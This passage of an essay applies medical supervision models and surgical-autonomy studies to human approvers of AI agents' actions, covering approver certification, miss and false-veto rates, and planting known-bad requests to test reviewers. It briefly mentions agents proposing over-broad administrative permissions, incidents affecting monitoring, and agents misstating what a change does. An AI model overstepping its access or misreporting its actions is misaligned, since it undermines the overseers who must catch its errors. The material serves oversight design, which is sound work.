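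The three qualities come from a general theory of trust that Mayer and colleagues published in 1995. According to the 2024 chapter on trust, belief in the other party's good intentions distinguishes trust from a bet, since someone placing a bet would also want to know about the other two qualities, ability and integrity. It is unclear what would justify believing that an agent has good intentions. A company that relies on the agent's error rate doesn't have to settle that question, but by the chapter's definition it is betting on the agent more than trusting it.

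Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education*, build on this proposal but identify where the analogy fails. In their account, an AI system, unlike a trainee, does not learn from a supervisor's corrections and is not morally accountable for what happens. It may also get worse without warning when its developer updates the model, so any decision to trust it needs repeated checks.

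Patil and colleagues offer six levels of entrustment for AI. Level 0 covers uses they would exclude, such as unreviewed decisions about admissions or grades. Levels 1 to 5 run from clerical help to informing a committee's judgement of a student. These levels are easy to confuse with those for trainees, but they are closer to risk classes. A higher level means less supervision for a trainee but more for a use of AI, because an unreviewed error would do more damage.

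Treating the agent as a trainee helps an organisation decide how often the agent must stop and ask, but even a thorough assessment of the agent doesn't show which employee should answer.

For that, the company has to treat the approver as the person it is entrusting. Patil and colleagues similarly separate trust in an AI system from trust in the learner who uses it. An approver supervises the agent's work, which corresponds to level 5 on the scale for trainees. Many people may move into this role. Participants in *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026) expected AI agents to shift their work from doing tasks to supervising them, while they remained responsible for the consequences.

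Level 5 comes after level 4, so a trainee would normally be able to do an activity alone before supervising others. This suggests that someone who approves an agent's changes to database permissions should be able to make such changes without help. That is a sensible minimum, but it may not be enough, because someone could be good at writing commands and careless at reviewing them. An engineer who writes a command knows what it is for, while a reviewer has to work out what the agent was trying to do and notice if the command does anything else.

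Supervising an agent also differs from supervising a junior resident. A senior resident can watch the junior at work, learn their weaknesses over months and expect a call when something looks wrong. An approver may see only a request and an explanation. If the agent misjudges its limits, it may not ask for help, so the company has to rely on its software to stop the agent at the right moments. The next version of the agent may also make different mistakes from the ones an approver has learned to expect.

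For these reasons, it is better to treat approving as an EPA of its own than to assume that people who can do a task can also approve it. The five levels then apply to the approver's work:

1. The trainee approver watches a senior engineer decide on requests.
2. The trainee decides, and the senior engineer checks each decision before the agent can proceed.
3. The trainee decides alone, with the senior engineer quickly available.
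4. The approver decides alone, and a colleague may review some decisions later.
5. The approver supervises other approvers.

### A draft EPA for database permission changes

Ten Cate and Taylor recommend describing an EPA in eight sections. The table uses those sections to describe the riskiest technical action in the example company. The numbers are illustrative, and a real company would have to set its own.

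| Section | Draft |
|---|---|
| Title | Approving database permission changes proposed by an agent |
| Specification and limitations | The approver looks up the current permissions, reads the proposed command, works out who would gain or lose access, and compares this with what the requester needs. The approver then approves, edits or rejects the change and records a reason. The EPA excludes changes to the agent's own access, changes that affect security logs or monitoring, and changes that the approver requested. |
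| Risks in case of failure | Employees could copy or alter customer records without a good reason, and the company might not notice for months. A mistaken rejection could stop an analyst from working. |
| Most relevant competencies | Database administration, data protection, communication with colleagues |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | The approver knows what each database role allows, including permissions it inherits from other roles, and can check this without relying on the agent's explanation. They refer unclear requests to someone else. They have made 20 permission changes themselves and reviewed 20 agent requests alongside a senior engineer. |
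| Sources of evidence | Two senior engineers each observe three reviews, and one of them discusses unusual cases with the approver. The approver also judges a set of test requests, some of which are known to be harmful. |
| Supervision level and timing | Level 3 once the evidence is satisfactory, and level 4 after three more months and a second formal decision |
| Expiry | Six months without practice, or a major change to the database or the agent |

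The title uses an "-ing" verb and a plural, as ten Cate and Taylor advise, to show that the permission covers future requests of this type and not just one. They also advise against words such as "safely" or "skilfully" in a title, because the EPA describes the work and the assessment measures how well a person does it.

The limitations deserve as much care as the title. After OpenAI's two incidents, it makes sense to leave changes that affect monitoring to the people responsible for the monitoring system. The ban on approving one's own requests guards against the kind of insider that the cyber agencies described. An approver who changes jobs may temporarily need a narrower permission. In Ten Cate and Taylor's example, a resident cleared for complex births at a general hospital moves to a specialist centre and needs closer supervision for a while. Similarly, an engineer who transfers from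 the customer database to the payroll database could reasonably go back to level 2 or 3.

The discussion of unusual cases could follow the four questions ten Cate and Taylor suggest for trainees: whether the person knows what to do, whether they have the background knowledge, whether they are aware of the risks, and what they would do if something unexpected happened. The senior engineer might describe an analyst who needs to read billing data and an agent that proposes a role with full administrative control, as happened at Anthropic. A good candidate would notice that the role grants too much, suggest a narrower one, and explain how to find out what the role allows. The engineer could add that the analyst's manager is demanding access within ten minutes and nobody senior is answering the phone.

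A medium-sized company may struggle to find enough people for the formal decision. If only one senior engineer understands the permissions, that engineer cannot credibly certify their own ability. Small residency programmes have a similar difficulty, and ACGME lets them fill their committees with teaching staff from related programmes and with other health professionals who teach and evaluate the residents. The company could likewise invite a database specialist from a supplier or partner firm to observe some reviews.

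The expiry rule covers more than the medical one, in which permission lapses because a skill fades without practice. An approver who reviews requests every day might still become less reliable after the agent is updated, because the behavior they learned to watch for has changed. The company would have to decide which updates are large enough to require a new assessment, and could start by repeating the test requests after every update.

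The company would need separate EPAs for approving payments and for approving customer emails. Its senior engineer might then be at level 4 for permission changes and level 1 for payments, with the levels reversed for the accounts clerk.

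## What happened to patients when residents had more autonomy

An attending who lets a resident work with less supervision is in effect predicting that patients will be safe, and researchers can check that prediction against hospital records. In most studies, patients fared about as well when residents had more autonomy. But attendings tend to give autonomy to capable residents with straightforward patients, so the good results may reflect the attending's choice as much as the resident's skill.

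Older research mostly compared residents with fully trained doctors. Van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, collected 97 studies, of which 43 made this comparison. Researchers found no significant difference in 31 of the 43, and worse results where residents were involved in nine. In the other three, the fully trained doctors' patients did worse, which Van der Leeuw and colleagues attributed to selection bias, meaning that the two groups of patients probably differed from the start. They concluded that residents mostly matched fully trained doctors when hospitals had arranged dedicated supervision and extra operating time. Because these studies mostly measured how well a resident and a supervisor do together, they don't show how far the supervisor can safely step back.

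### Operations without a scrubbed attending

Better evidence on that question comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where a nurse in the operating room records how closely the attending supervised. Researchers have focused on whether the attending scrubbed in, which means washing and putting on sterile clothing. An attending who hasn't scrubbed in can watch and advise but can't take over the operation immediately.

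*Association between operative autonomy of surgical residents and patient outcomes* (Oliver, Kunac and colleagues, 2022) covers 1,319,020 operations from July 2004 to September 2019. Residents performed 138,750 of them without an attending scrubbed in, residents and attendings performed 871,546 together, and attendings performed the other 308,724 alone.

The patients in these groups differed, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They used facts such as the patient's age, general health and exact procedure to estimate how likely each operation was to go to a resident without a scrubbed attending. They then paired each operation that went to one of these residents with an operation that had a similar estimated likelihood but a different surgeon or closer supervision. If the recorded facts capture everything important, the two operations in each pair differ only in who operated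 or how closely they were supervised.

Oliver and colleagues matched 137,749 operations that residents performed without a scrubbed attending to operations that residents and attendings performed together. The odds of death within 30 days were 1.03 times as high without a scrubbed attending. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.97 to 1.11, which includes 1, or no difference. The odds ratio was also 1.03 in 101,130 pairs comparing residents with attendings who operated alone, with an interval of 0.95 to 1.12. In both comparisons, complications were about equally common in the two groups. Residents' operations took a median of 80 minutes, compared with 70 for attendings operating alone.

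The samples are large and the intervals fairly narrow. If about 12 in every 1,000 patients die, an odds ratio of 1.11 would mean slightly more than one extra death per 1,000 operations, so the data are consistent with a small harm but not a large one. Oliver and colleagues concluded that efforts to increase autonomy are "both safe and needed".

Residents with more autonomy still had much closer supervision than an attending at home with a phone could give. In a later sample from the same records, when no attending was scrubbed, the attending was in the operating room for 90.7% of operations and elsewhere in the operating suite for the rest. An attending in the room could watch, speak up, and scrub in if the operation started to go wrong.

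### The same hospitals and a different answer

That later sample comes from *Patient Surgical Outcomes When Surgery Residents Are the Primary Surgeon* (Kashner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 862,425 non-emergency operations over the same 15 years. A resident was the main surgeon in all of them, and attendings scrubbed in for 733,997 (85%).

Patients whose attending scrubbed in were more likely to die within 30 days (10,670 deaths, or 1.5%) than other patients (1,581 deaths, or 1.2%), perhaps because their operations were harder. Those operations averaged 19.0 on the scale that the national fee schedule uses to value a procedure, compared with 13.6 for the rest. The patients were also slightly sicker and the residents slightly less experienced.

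Once Kashner and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the result reversed. They estimated that patients whose attendings scrubbed in would have had 14.2% higher odds of death if the attendings had not. The paper's abstract describes this as 14.2% fewer deaths, but their figures imply a reduction of about 12%, from 16.57 deaths per 1,000 patients without scrubbing in to 14.54 with it.

The interval around the 14.2% is very wide, from 0.3% to 29.9%. Kashner and colleagues' central estimate is 2.03 extra deaths per 1,000 operations, or about one in 500. The low end is 0.04 per 1,000, or one in 25,000, which no hospital could detect in its own records. The high end is 4.26 per 1,000, or one in 235, and few attendings would give residents more autonomy if they believed that figure. The central estimate comes to 13,700 deaths averted across all of the department's operations over the 15 years,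 with an interval from 270 to 28,800.

The evidence on other harms is firmer than the evidence on deaths. Without scrubbed attendings, the odds of a complication would have been 7.9% higher (interval 2.0% to 14.0%) and the odds of readmission 17.5% higher (11.2% to 24.2%).

### Two questions about one set of operations

Oliver and colleagues found that scrubbing in made no clear difference, while Kashner and colleagues found that it saved lives. Both can be right because they asked about different patients. Kashner and colleagues make this point, and potential-outcomes notation makes it precise.

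Y(1) is the patient's outcome if the attending scrubs in, and Y(0) is the outcome if the attending doesn't. An outcome is 1 if the patient dies within 30 days and 0 if the patient survives. The effect of leaving the resident to operate is Y(0) − Y(1). Each patient has both potential outcomes, but the hospital observes only one, so researchers can only estimate the average effect over a group of patients.

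Oliver and colleagues started from the operations without a scrubbed attending and looked for similar ones with one. They therefore estimated

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = 0]

which is the average extra risk among patients whose attending chose not to scrub. Kashner and colleagues estimated

E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = 1]

which is the average extra risk that patients whose attending did scrub would have faced without it. If attendings are good at choosing which operations to leave, the first quantity will be close to zero even when the second is large.

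Suppose a hospital performs 6,000 routine operations and 4,000 difficult ones. In routine operations, 5 patients in 1,000 die whether or not the attending scrubs in. In difficult ones, 15 in 1,000 die if the attending scrubs in and 20 in 1,000 die otherwise. The attendings leave 2,000 routine operations to residents and scrub in for the rest.

| | Routine, not scrubbed | Routine, scrubbed | Difficult, scrubbed |
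|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 2,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Deaths that occur | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Deaths if the attendings had done the opposite | 10 | 20 | 80 |

A researcher who matches the 2,000 operations left to residents with similar ones will find the matches among the routine operations where an attending scrubbed in. The death rate is 5 per 1,000 in both groups, so the researcher correctly reports that autonomy did no harm in the operations left to residents. But across all 8,000 operations with a scrubbed attending, 80 patients die, and 100 would have died if the attendings had stood back, an extra 2.5 deaths per 1,000. The raw comparison wrongly suggests that attendings raise the death rate, since 10 in 1,000 patients die with a scrubbed attending and 5 in 1,000 without.

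If the attendings left the same number of operations to residents but chose them at random, they would leave about 1,200 routine operations and 800 difficult ones. Of those 2,000 patients, 22 would die, compared with 18 if the attendings had scrubbed in. The residents' skill and freedom have not changed, so the four extra deaths come entirely from how the attendings chose the operations.

Kashner and colleagues' real figures fit this pattern. Patients left to residents died at a rate of 12.31 per 1,000. The other patients were at considerably higher risk. By the model's estimate, they would have died at a rate of 16.57 per 1,000 if no attending had scrubbed in. Scrubbing in reduced that rate to 14.54, which was still higher than the rate for the residents' patients. An attending can therefore prevent deaths and still have a higher death rate than a resident working without one.

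### What the estimate depends on

In the example, no difficult operation is observed without a scrubbed attending, so the 80 deaths in the last column are based on an assumed risk. Kashner and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They had too few operations without a scrubbed attending to match one to every operation that had one, so they fitted a statistical model to both groups together and used it to predict what would have happened otherwise. The model accounted for the patient, the procedure, the resident's year of training and the hospital.

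The prediction depends on the model's assumptions, mainly that, after these adjustments, nothing else that affects survival also affects whether the attending scrubs. Kashner and colleagues ran a statistical test for leftover bias and found no sign of it, but they acknowledge that their tests can reveal bias and can't prove there is none. They also had no data on how skilled the attendings were.

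This assumption is less plausible if attendings choose well. A good attending notices things that never reach a database, such as a patient who looks worse than the test results suggest, or a resident who seems unsure of the anatomy. The more attendings rely on such impressions, the less a researcher can adjust for their choices. Attendings probably scrub in for patients who are riskier than their records suggest. If so, the patients left to residents are safer than their matches, and autonomy looks better than it is. Kashner and colleagues would then have underestimated the benefit of scrubbing in, and Oliver and colleagues could have missed a small harm from autonomy.

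The main model also estimates one odds ratio for all the operations combined, which Kashner and colleagues then apply to the patients whose attendings scrubbed. That estimate alone doesn't show that scrubbing in helps those patients more than the others. The difference appears when the estimate is compared with the result of Oliver and colleagues' matched analysis, and the two intervals overlap. Both teams could have obtained their results if not scrubbing raised the odds of death by 5% for everybody. Good choices by attendings may plausibly explain the difference, but chance could account for much of it.

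Some evidence suggests that the effect varies from case to case. Kashner and colleagues cite another matched study of the department's records, covering 11,181 general surgery operations without a scrubbed attending, which found no significant difference in deaths or complications. When the researchers instead ran a regression on the whole sample, they found more complications without a scrubbed attending. One would expect this if attendings mostly stood back when it was safe.

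Kashner and colleagues also looked at each surgical specialty separately. Without a scrubbed attending, the estimated odds of death were 75.6% higher in chest surgery, 55.7% higher in surgery on blood vessels outside the heart and 38.0% higher in orthopaedics. General surgery showed no clear effect. Urology showed the opposite, with more deaths when the attending scrubbed. This is probably because attending urologists scrub in for patients who are sicker in ways the records don't capture. The same may be true in other specialties.

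### How well attendings choose

Attendings leave the simpler operations to residents. *Why Not This Case?* (Tsui, Kunac and colleagues, 2024) examined 618,578 general and vascular operations at Veterans Affairs teaching hospitals. Residents performed only 6.2% of them without a scrubbed attending. Those operations averaged 10.4 on the fee schedule's scale, compared with 14.4 when the attending was the main surgeon and 14.8 when a resident operated with the attending scrubbed.

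Besides choosing a simple operation, the attending has to judge the resident. *Is the operative autonomy granted to a resident consistent with operative performance quality* (2018) covers 8,798 assessments in which 429 attending surgeons rated the work of 496 residents and recorded how much autonomy they had given them. In 80% of the assessments, autonomy matched performance, meaning that the resident either performed well enough for independent practice and had meaningful autonomy, or did neither. In 13.8%, the resident had meaningful autonomy but did not perform at that level. In the rest, the resident performed at that level but did not have meaningful autonomy.

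Attendings gave more freedom than the performance justified in about one assessment in seven. Some of those were probably reasonable decisions that turned out badly, since an attending has to decide before seeing how the operation goes. The 80% may also be too high, because the same surgeon gave both ratings and might rate a resident more kindly after trusting them. Among fifth-year residents, the more common mismatch was too little autonomy. Ten of the surgeons never gave a resident meaningful autonomy.

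Kazaure, Roman and Sosa (2012), in *The resident as surgeon*, analysed 912 gallbladder, appendix and hernia operations that residents performed without a scrubbed attending. After adjustment, the odds of a complication were 1.2 times as high as in other operations, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.8. They concluded that attendings seemed to exercise "good judgment" about supervision. That may be true, but the evidence is thin because the interval includes 80% higher odds. Patients in these 912 operations were also more often emergencies than other patients were, so attendings don't always reserve autonomy for the calmest situations.

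A British study shows how selection can still affect results after careful adjustment. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (Goh, Png and colleagues, 2026) followed patients aged 60 or over at 77 hospitals. Residents performed 8,309 operations with a consultant in the operating theatre and 3,056 without one, so "unsupervised" residents were closer to working alone than those in the American records. The risk of death over four months was almost identical in the two groups, with a hazard ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.88 to 1.16). A hazard ratio compares how quickly deaths or other events occur in two groups, and 1 again means no difference.

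On several other measures, the unsupervised residents' patients did much better. Their risk of another operation was 39% lower, their risk of a heart attack 45% lower and their risk of acute kidney injury 58% lower. The supervised group started with more kidney failure (9.3% against 6.1%) and more patients with life-threatening illness. Goh and colleagues adjusted for patients' health but evidently couldn't remove the whole difference, since a consultant's presence doesn't cause kidney injury. That also makes the equal death rates harder to interpret, because if the unsupervised residents had healthier patients, their death rate perhaps ought to have been lower.

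### When the consultant steps in

Royal Papworth Hospital, a specialist heart and lung centre in Cambridge, lets some residents in the last months of their training perform heart surgery without a consultant scrubbed in. By then they have typically trained in heart surgery for at least six years and performed more than 150 operations under direct supervision. *Comparing Early and Long-Term Outcomes* (Kumar, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compares ten years of these operations with consultant-led ones.

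Residents led 5,124 operations. A consultant scrubbed in from the start in 4,207 of them, and residents began the other 917 alone. A consultant scrubbed in partway through 114 of those 917 (12.4%), either because of a complication or to help the operation along. Kumar and colleagues excluded these 114 and matched the remaining 803 with 803 consultant-led operations on patients with similar risk scores.

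Six of the residents' patients died in hospital, compared with 12 of the consultants' patients (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.19 to 1.33). Survival over up to ten years was also similar, with a hazard ratio of 1.05 (0.80 to 1.37). The interval for hospital deaths includes a 33% increase in the odds, which would matter to most patients, although Kumar and colleagues say that these intervals "exclude clinically significant effect sizes". The matching was also incomplete. Operations combining bypass grafts with valve surgery still made up 22.0% of the consultants' cases and 14.6% of the residents', and consultants performed more operations on multiple valves.

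Leaving out the 114 operations is a bigger problem, because it means the researchers selected the residents' operations partly by how they turned out. The remaining 803 went smoothly enough for the consultant to stay out, which nobody could have known when the consultant decided to let the resident operate. The consultants' group, by contrast, still includes operations that ran into trouble.

The residents' apparent advantage would disappear if eight of the 114 patients died. Deaths among the 917 patients whose operations began without a scrubbed consultant would then total 14, or 1.5%, the same as the consultants' rate. Eight deaths may be too pessimistic, because consultants scrubbed in for some of these operations only to keep them moving. But to judge the decision to let a resident operate alone, researchers have to count every operation that began that way, including those a consultant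 finished. Clinical trials do the same when they analyse patients by the treatment they were assigned, whatever happened afterwards.

The Veterans Affairs studies probably have this weakness too, although it is less visible. Kashner and colleagues count an attending as scrubbed if they scrub in at any point before or during the operation. If a resident's operation goes wrong and the attending then scrubs in, it can therefore move into the supervised group when the patient is already at higher risk of death. This would make the operations that stay with residents look safer than they are and scrubbing in look less useful than it is.

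For the 114 operations, the consultants had picked residents who were at the very end of training and whom they knew well, and generally gave them lower-risk patients. A consultant still had to scrub in for about one operation in eight. The hospital's good results came from choosing carefully and from having someone ready to step in when the choice turned out to be wrong.

### A randomised trial on the wards

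Researchers could avoid selection bias by assigning supervision at random. Finn, Metlay and Chang (2018), in *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision*, did this on a general medical ward at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Twenty-two attendings each worked under two arrangements, in random order, over nine months. This crossover design lets each attending serve as their own comparison.

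Under standard supervision, attendings directly oversaw the care of new patients but discussed existing patients with the residents later in the day. Under increased supervision, attendings also joined the residents' morning rounds to see existing patients. Trained nurses reviewed the charts of 1,259 patients, covering 5,772 days of care, for medical errors.

Finn and colleagues found 107.6 errors per 1,000 patient-days with standard supervision (interval 85.8 to 133.7) and 91.1 with increased supervision (76.9 to 104.0). Chance could easily produce a drop of this size, 15.3% (p = 0.21), and they reported no significant difference in safety.

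The trial may have been too small to detect a benefit from the extra supervision. Frank's *See One, Do One, Call Me Later*, a review of the trial for a medical education podcast, notes that the researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a 40% difference, a figure taken from a study of how pediatricians hand over patients. A trial of that size will usually miss a 15% improvement even if it is real. Frank calls the trial "possibly-underpowered" and points out that preventable harm also fell, from 80 to 70.9 per 1,000 patient-days, although that difference was not significant either.

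A rough calculation from the two published error rates and their intervals, ignoring the crossover design, suggests that the true effect of increased supervision was somewhere between 35% fewer errors and 11% more. A huge benefit and a large harm are therefore both unlikely, but the trial was too underpowered to distinguish between no benefit and a cut of a fifth or a quarter, which many hospitals would pay for.

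The trial also didn't include residents working without supervision. In the interview *Is More Supervision of Medical Residents Always Better for Patient Care?*, Finn and Iyasere (2018) explain that under both arrangements, senior doctors saw every patient daily, reviewed their test results and discussed their care with the residents. The main difference was that the standard arrangement let residents make a plan before the attending reviewed it. The attendings were also unusually good teachers, since Frank reports that the researchers recruited 22 of the hospital's 24 top-rated ones. Less skilled supervisors might have contributed less when they joined rounds, or missed more when they stayed away.

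The effects on the residents were clearer. First-year residents spoke for 55 minutes on rounds when an attending was present and 64 minutes when not. In surveys, 72% of their responses described feeling autonomous with an attending present, compared with 91% without. They also felt less efficient when an attending was present. The attendings, however, thought patients received better care when an attending joined rounds. The trial doesn't establish that residents learned less, because, as Frank notes, it didn't measure how effective the teaching was. Residents who spoke less may have learned by listening.

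Still, training is meant to prepare residents to work alone, and safety figures for a single month don't measure that. A resident who never makes a plan alone will have to make the first one as a fully trained doctor, with nobody reviewing it. Finn and Iyasere argue that programmes should adjust supervision to their own residents and not assume that more is always better. That is reasonable advice, but their trial doesn't show how much supervision a hospital can remove without harming patients.

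### From the operating room to the approval gate

The evidence supports giving a resident more freedom only when a competent judge who knows both the patient and the resident thinks the case is suitable. If a hospital told its attendings to leave twice as many operations to residents, the extra operations would be ones that attendings now scrub in for. Oliver and colleagues' reassuring result doesn't cover those patients, and Kashner and colleagues' estimate suggests that some of them would die.

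An approval gate often has nobody who, like an attending, judges what each person can handle. In the example company, software would send a supplier payment to the accounts clerk because a setting names the clerk. The software can read the amount and bank details, but it can't draw on months of working with the clerk to judge whether the invoice is beyond them. A company that wants results like the hospitals' needs someone to make that judgement, or at least to design the settings around specific people and kinds of request.

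The comparison is also weaker because a supervisor can step in during an operation. Most of the Veterans Affairs residents had an attending in the room, and Papworth's consultants rescued one operation in eight. A heart operation lasts for hours, which gives a consultant time to notice trouble and scrub in. An approver can decide in seconds, and the agent may send the payment immediately afterwards. The medical results therefore probably make leaving an approver alone look safer than it is.

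Companies will face the same statistical problems in their own records. Suppose that 2% of the permission changes a senior engineer approves lead to an incident, compared with 1% for a junior colleague. If the company sends the hard requests to the senior engineer, it should expect figures like these, and giving the junior engineer more of the hard requests could be a serious mistake. To find out which engineer is the better approver, the company would have to compare them on similar requests, ideally by assigning some at random.

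The log should also show who received each request first. Suppose the junior engineer passes the ten most difficult requests to the senior one. If the log records only who made the final decision, the junior's record will look clean for the same reason the Papworth residents' did. The junior was right to pass those requests on, but the clean record is no evidence that they could have handled them alone.

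## Measuring whether a person can catch an agent's errors

A company may take months to discover that someone approved a harmful action, if it finds out at all, so waiting for incidents is a poor way to judge an approver. The company can learn more by working out what a competent approver has to do and testing whether this person can do it.

Passi and Singh concluded from their laboratory fieldwork that effective oversight has four components: knowing what the agent can do and where it fails, observing what it is doing, controlling its behaviour, and intervening in time when something goes wrong. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button only helps someone who can tell when to press it. In the agents they observed, builders had focused on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent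 has done.

### What the approver has to supply

Some failures of oversight have little to do with the approver. Passi and Singh cite a study in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two cities where US presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer. Even an expert would soon fall behind if they had to read a log like that for every request. The table divides each component among the approver, the software and the employer.

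| Component | Approver | Interface | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Understands the subject and the agent's typical mistakes | Explains what the agent's tools do | Provides training and announces updates to the agent |
| Observation | Reads the evidence and notices what is wrong | Shows the exact action and the steps that led to it | Gives the approver access to the relevant records |
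| Control | Chooses a suitable response | Lets the approver edit, reject or limit the action | Grants the authority to stop the agent |
| Intervention | Acts on a doubt in time | Holds the action until someone decides | Leaves enough time to check |

The approver's contribution has three parts, which another of the laboratory's tasks illustrates. An agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. This check requires knowledge of the subject, because the approver has to know that a walking fly moves those legs alternately. If the two lines didn't alternate, something had already gone wrong.

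The second part is knowledge of how the agent fails. A different error left the plot looking normal. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. An expert on flies who doesn't know that agents make such mistakes could easily miss this.

The third part is alertness, which means checking the fortieth plot as carefully as the first. Passi and Singh point out that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent when the reliable one is nearly always right.

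Each weakness needs a different remedy. A company can teach someone about database roles or brief them on the agent's recent mistakes, but neither will help much if that person is approving requests at the end of a ten-hour shift.

### Miss rate and false veto rate

An approver's miss rate is the share of harmful proposed actions they let through, and their false veto rate is the share of sound proposed actions they block. A company needs to measure both, because an approver can get a miss rate of zero by blocking everything or a false veto rate of zero by approving everything.

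Most approval logs record neither. They record how often the approver agreed with the agent, which depends on both rates and on how many of the requests were harmful. If h is the harmful share, M the miss rate and F the false veto rate, then

share approved = h × M + (1 − h) × (1 − F)

The log gives only the left-hand side of the equation. Very different approvers can produce the same value, as in this example with 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

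| Approver | Harmful requests blocked | Sound requests blocked | Share approved | Miss rate | False veto rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reads carefully | 15 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 93.6% | 25% | 5% |
| Rejects requests almost at random | 1 of 20 | 63 of 980 | 93.6% | 95% | 6.4% |

The high approval rate among Claude Code's users does not by itself show how many dangerous requests they would catch, so Anthropic had to plant a dangerous request to investigate that.

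Hospitals have the same difficulty with AI that reads scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 117,063 lung scans and 389 radiologists as a large academic health system introduced software that flags possible blood clots. Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% by the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, which would have lowered their false veto rate, or they may have begun to defer to the software, which would have raised their miss rate. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the figures fit either explanation.

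Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also measured how often radiologists moved the cursor over the software's alerts, as a sign of engagement. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of the flags. Those who did so for 8% and those who did so for 45% both agreed with 81%, although the researchers suggest that the 8% group was bypassing the software and the 45% group was checking it closely.

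The share of overrides that were correct is more informative, but it doesn't give the miss rate either. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* describes a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool about 2% of the time, and nearly nine in ten of those overrides were correct. The article uses this to argue for the value of human judgement, and the radiologists did catch hundreds of blood clots that the tool had missed.

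Two per cent of 32,000 is 640 overrides, of which perhaps 570 were correct. The radiologists missed 5% of the tool's mistakes if it made 600, but 43% if it made 1,000. To find out how many it made, someone has to re-examine scans on which the radiologist and the tool agreed. Similarly, a company that reviews only the actions its approvers rejected won't know how many errors they approved.

### Checklists and tests

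European law will make this a practical question for many employers. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

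In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to check whether an organisation complies. In the first, an auditor works through a checklist, which might cover whether the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an organisation could tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. There is also no clear point at which the checklist is complete, since an auditor could always add items about the overseer's skills or the length of a shift.

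The alternative is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs and override them correctly. The test measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it needs people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not apply to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test after the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running a test where the checklist leaves doubt.

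Bauer (2026) is more dismissive of paperwork in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, arguing that outsiders can see whether an employer assigned and trained somebody, but that this is a poor proxy for the person's ability to override a system. Bauer runs a compliance advisory firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but the experiments described below support the point.

People are relatively easy to test at approval gates because they decide on each request separately, and many requests have a right answer. A company can check, for example, whether a database role gives an analyst more access than the task requires. Langer and colleagues warn that some duties, such as judging fairness, have no such standard because people disagree about what counts as fair. A company would have similar trouble testing whether a clerk can spot an email that is slightly too blunt.

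### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known bad action that a company places among real requests to see whether the approver catches it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report commissioned by the Australian government, recommends testing overseers with invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of near misses.

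A tester at the example company could invent a case by taking a sound permission change and replacing its read-only role with one that can also alter records. The tester created the fault, so the right answer is known. Cases from the company's history take more work because the original decision may have been wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend having someone with ample time and resources evaluate each case to establish the right answer. For both kinds of case, the software has to block a seeded action even if the approver allows it, so that the test doesn't cause real damage.

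A good set of cases would cover each part of the approver's job. Some faults should require knowledge of the subject to catch, such as a role that inherits a dangerous permission from another role. Others should copy mistakes this agent has made, such as a false statement about what a change removes. The set also needs sound requests that look suspicious, because an approver could otherwise score well by rejecting anything unusual.

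Reid and colleagues want approvers to take the test under their normal workload. An approver who has an hour for each request may catch almost everything, which shows knowledge but not alertness. Comparing the two conditions is also useful, because if an engineer misses 2 of 50 errors when unhurried and 15 of 50 on a normal afternoon, more training in databases is unlikely to fix the problem. The test also has to last as long as a normal session. Anthropic's testers became much less likely to refuse the planted command as a session went on, so testing only the first few minutes would have overstated their vigilance.

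The report also recommends tracking approvals per hour, the time spent on each and the age of the queue, and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed that load, the company slows the agents down or adds reviewers. These figures can help identify an overloaded reviewer, but they can't replace the seeded errors, because a three-second approval may come from someone who has stopped reading or from an expert looking at a very simple request.

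The company should probably tell approvers that it plants errors, but not when. Secret tests could harm relations with staff, and people who expect an occasional planted error have a reason to keep reading. But if the company stops planting errors once someone has passed, the miss rate it measured may no longer be accurate for that person.

### How many errors to plant

A short test can catch a very poor approver but can't show that someone is very good. Suppose an approver's true miss rate is m. The chance of catching one seeded error is 1 − m, and the chance of catching n of them in a row, if the results are independent, is (1 − m)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below m, the company needs enough errors that someone with a miss rate of m or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

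(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − m)

For small m, this is roughly 3 ÷ m, so halving the miss rate the company will accept roughly doubles the length of the test. The last column of the table gives the number of errors needed if the company allows one miss.

| Miss rate to rule out | Seeded errors needed with no misses | Seeded errors needed with one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
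| 20% | 14 | 22 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
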